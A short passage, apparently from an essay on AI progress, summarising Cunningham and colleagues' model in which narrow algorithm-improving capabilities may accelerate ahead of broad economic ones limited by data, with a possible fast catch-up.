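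Cunningham and colleagues include a version of this disagreement in their model by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. They think the more likely near-term outcome is that narrow capabilities accelerate alone while a lack of data holds back the broad ones. Mathematics and software might then advance rapidly while most other work changes slowly. They add that a narrow system might still discover a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm while optimizing for benchmark scores, and broad capabilities could then catch up quickly.
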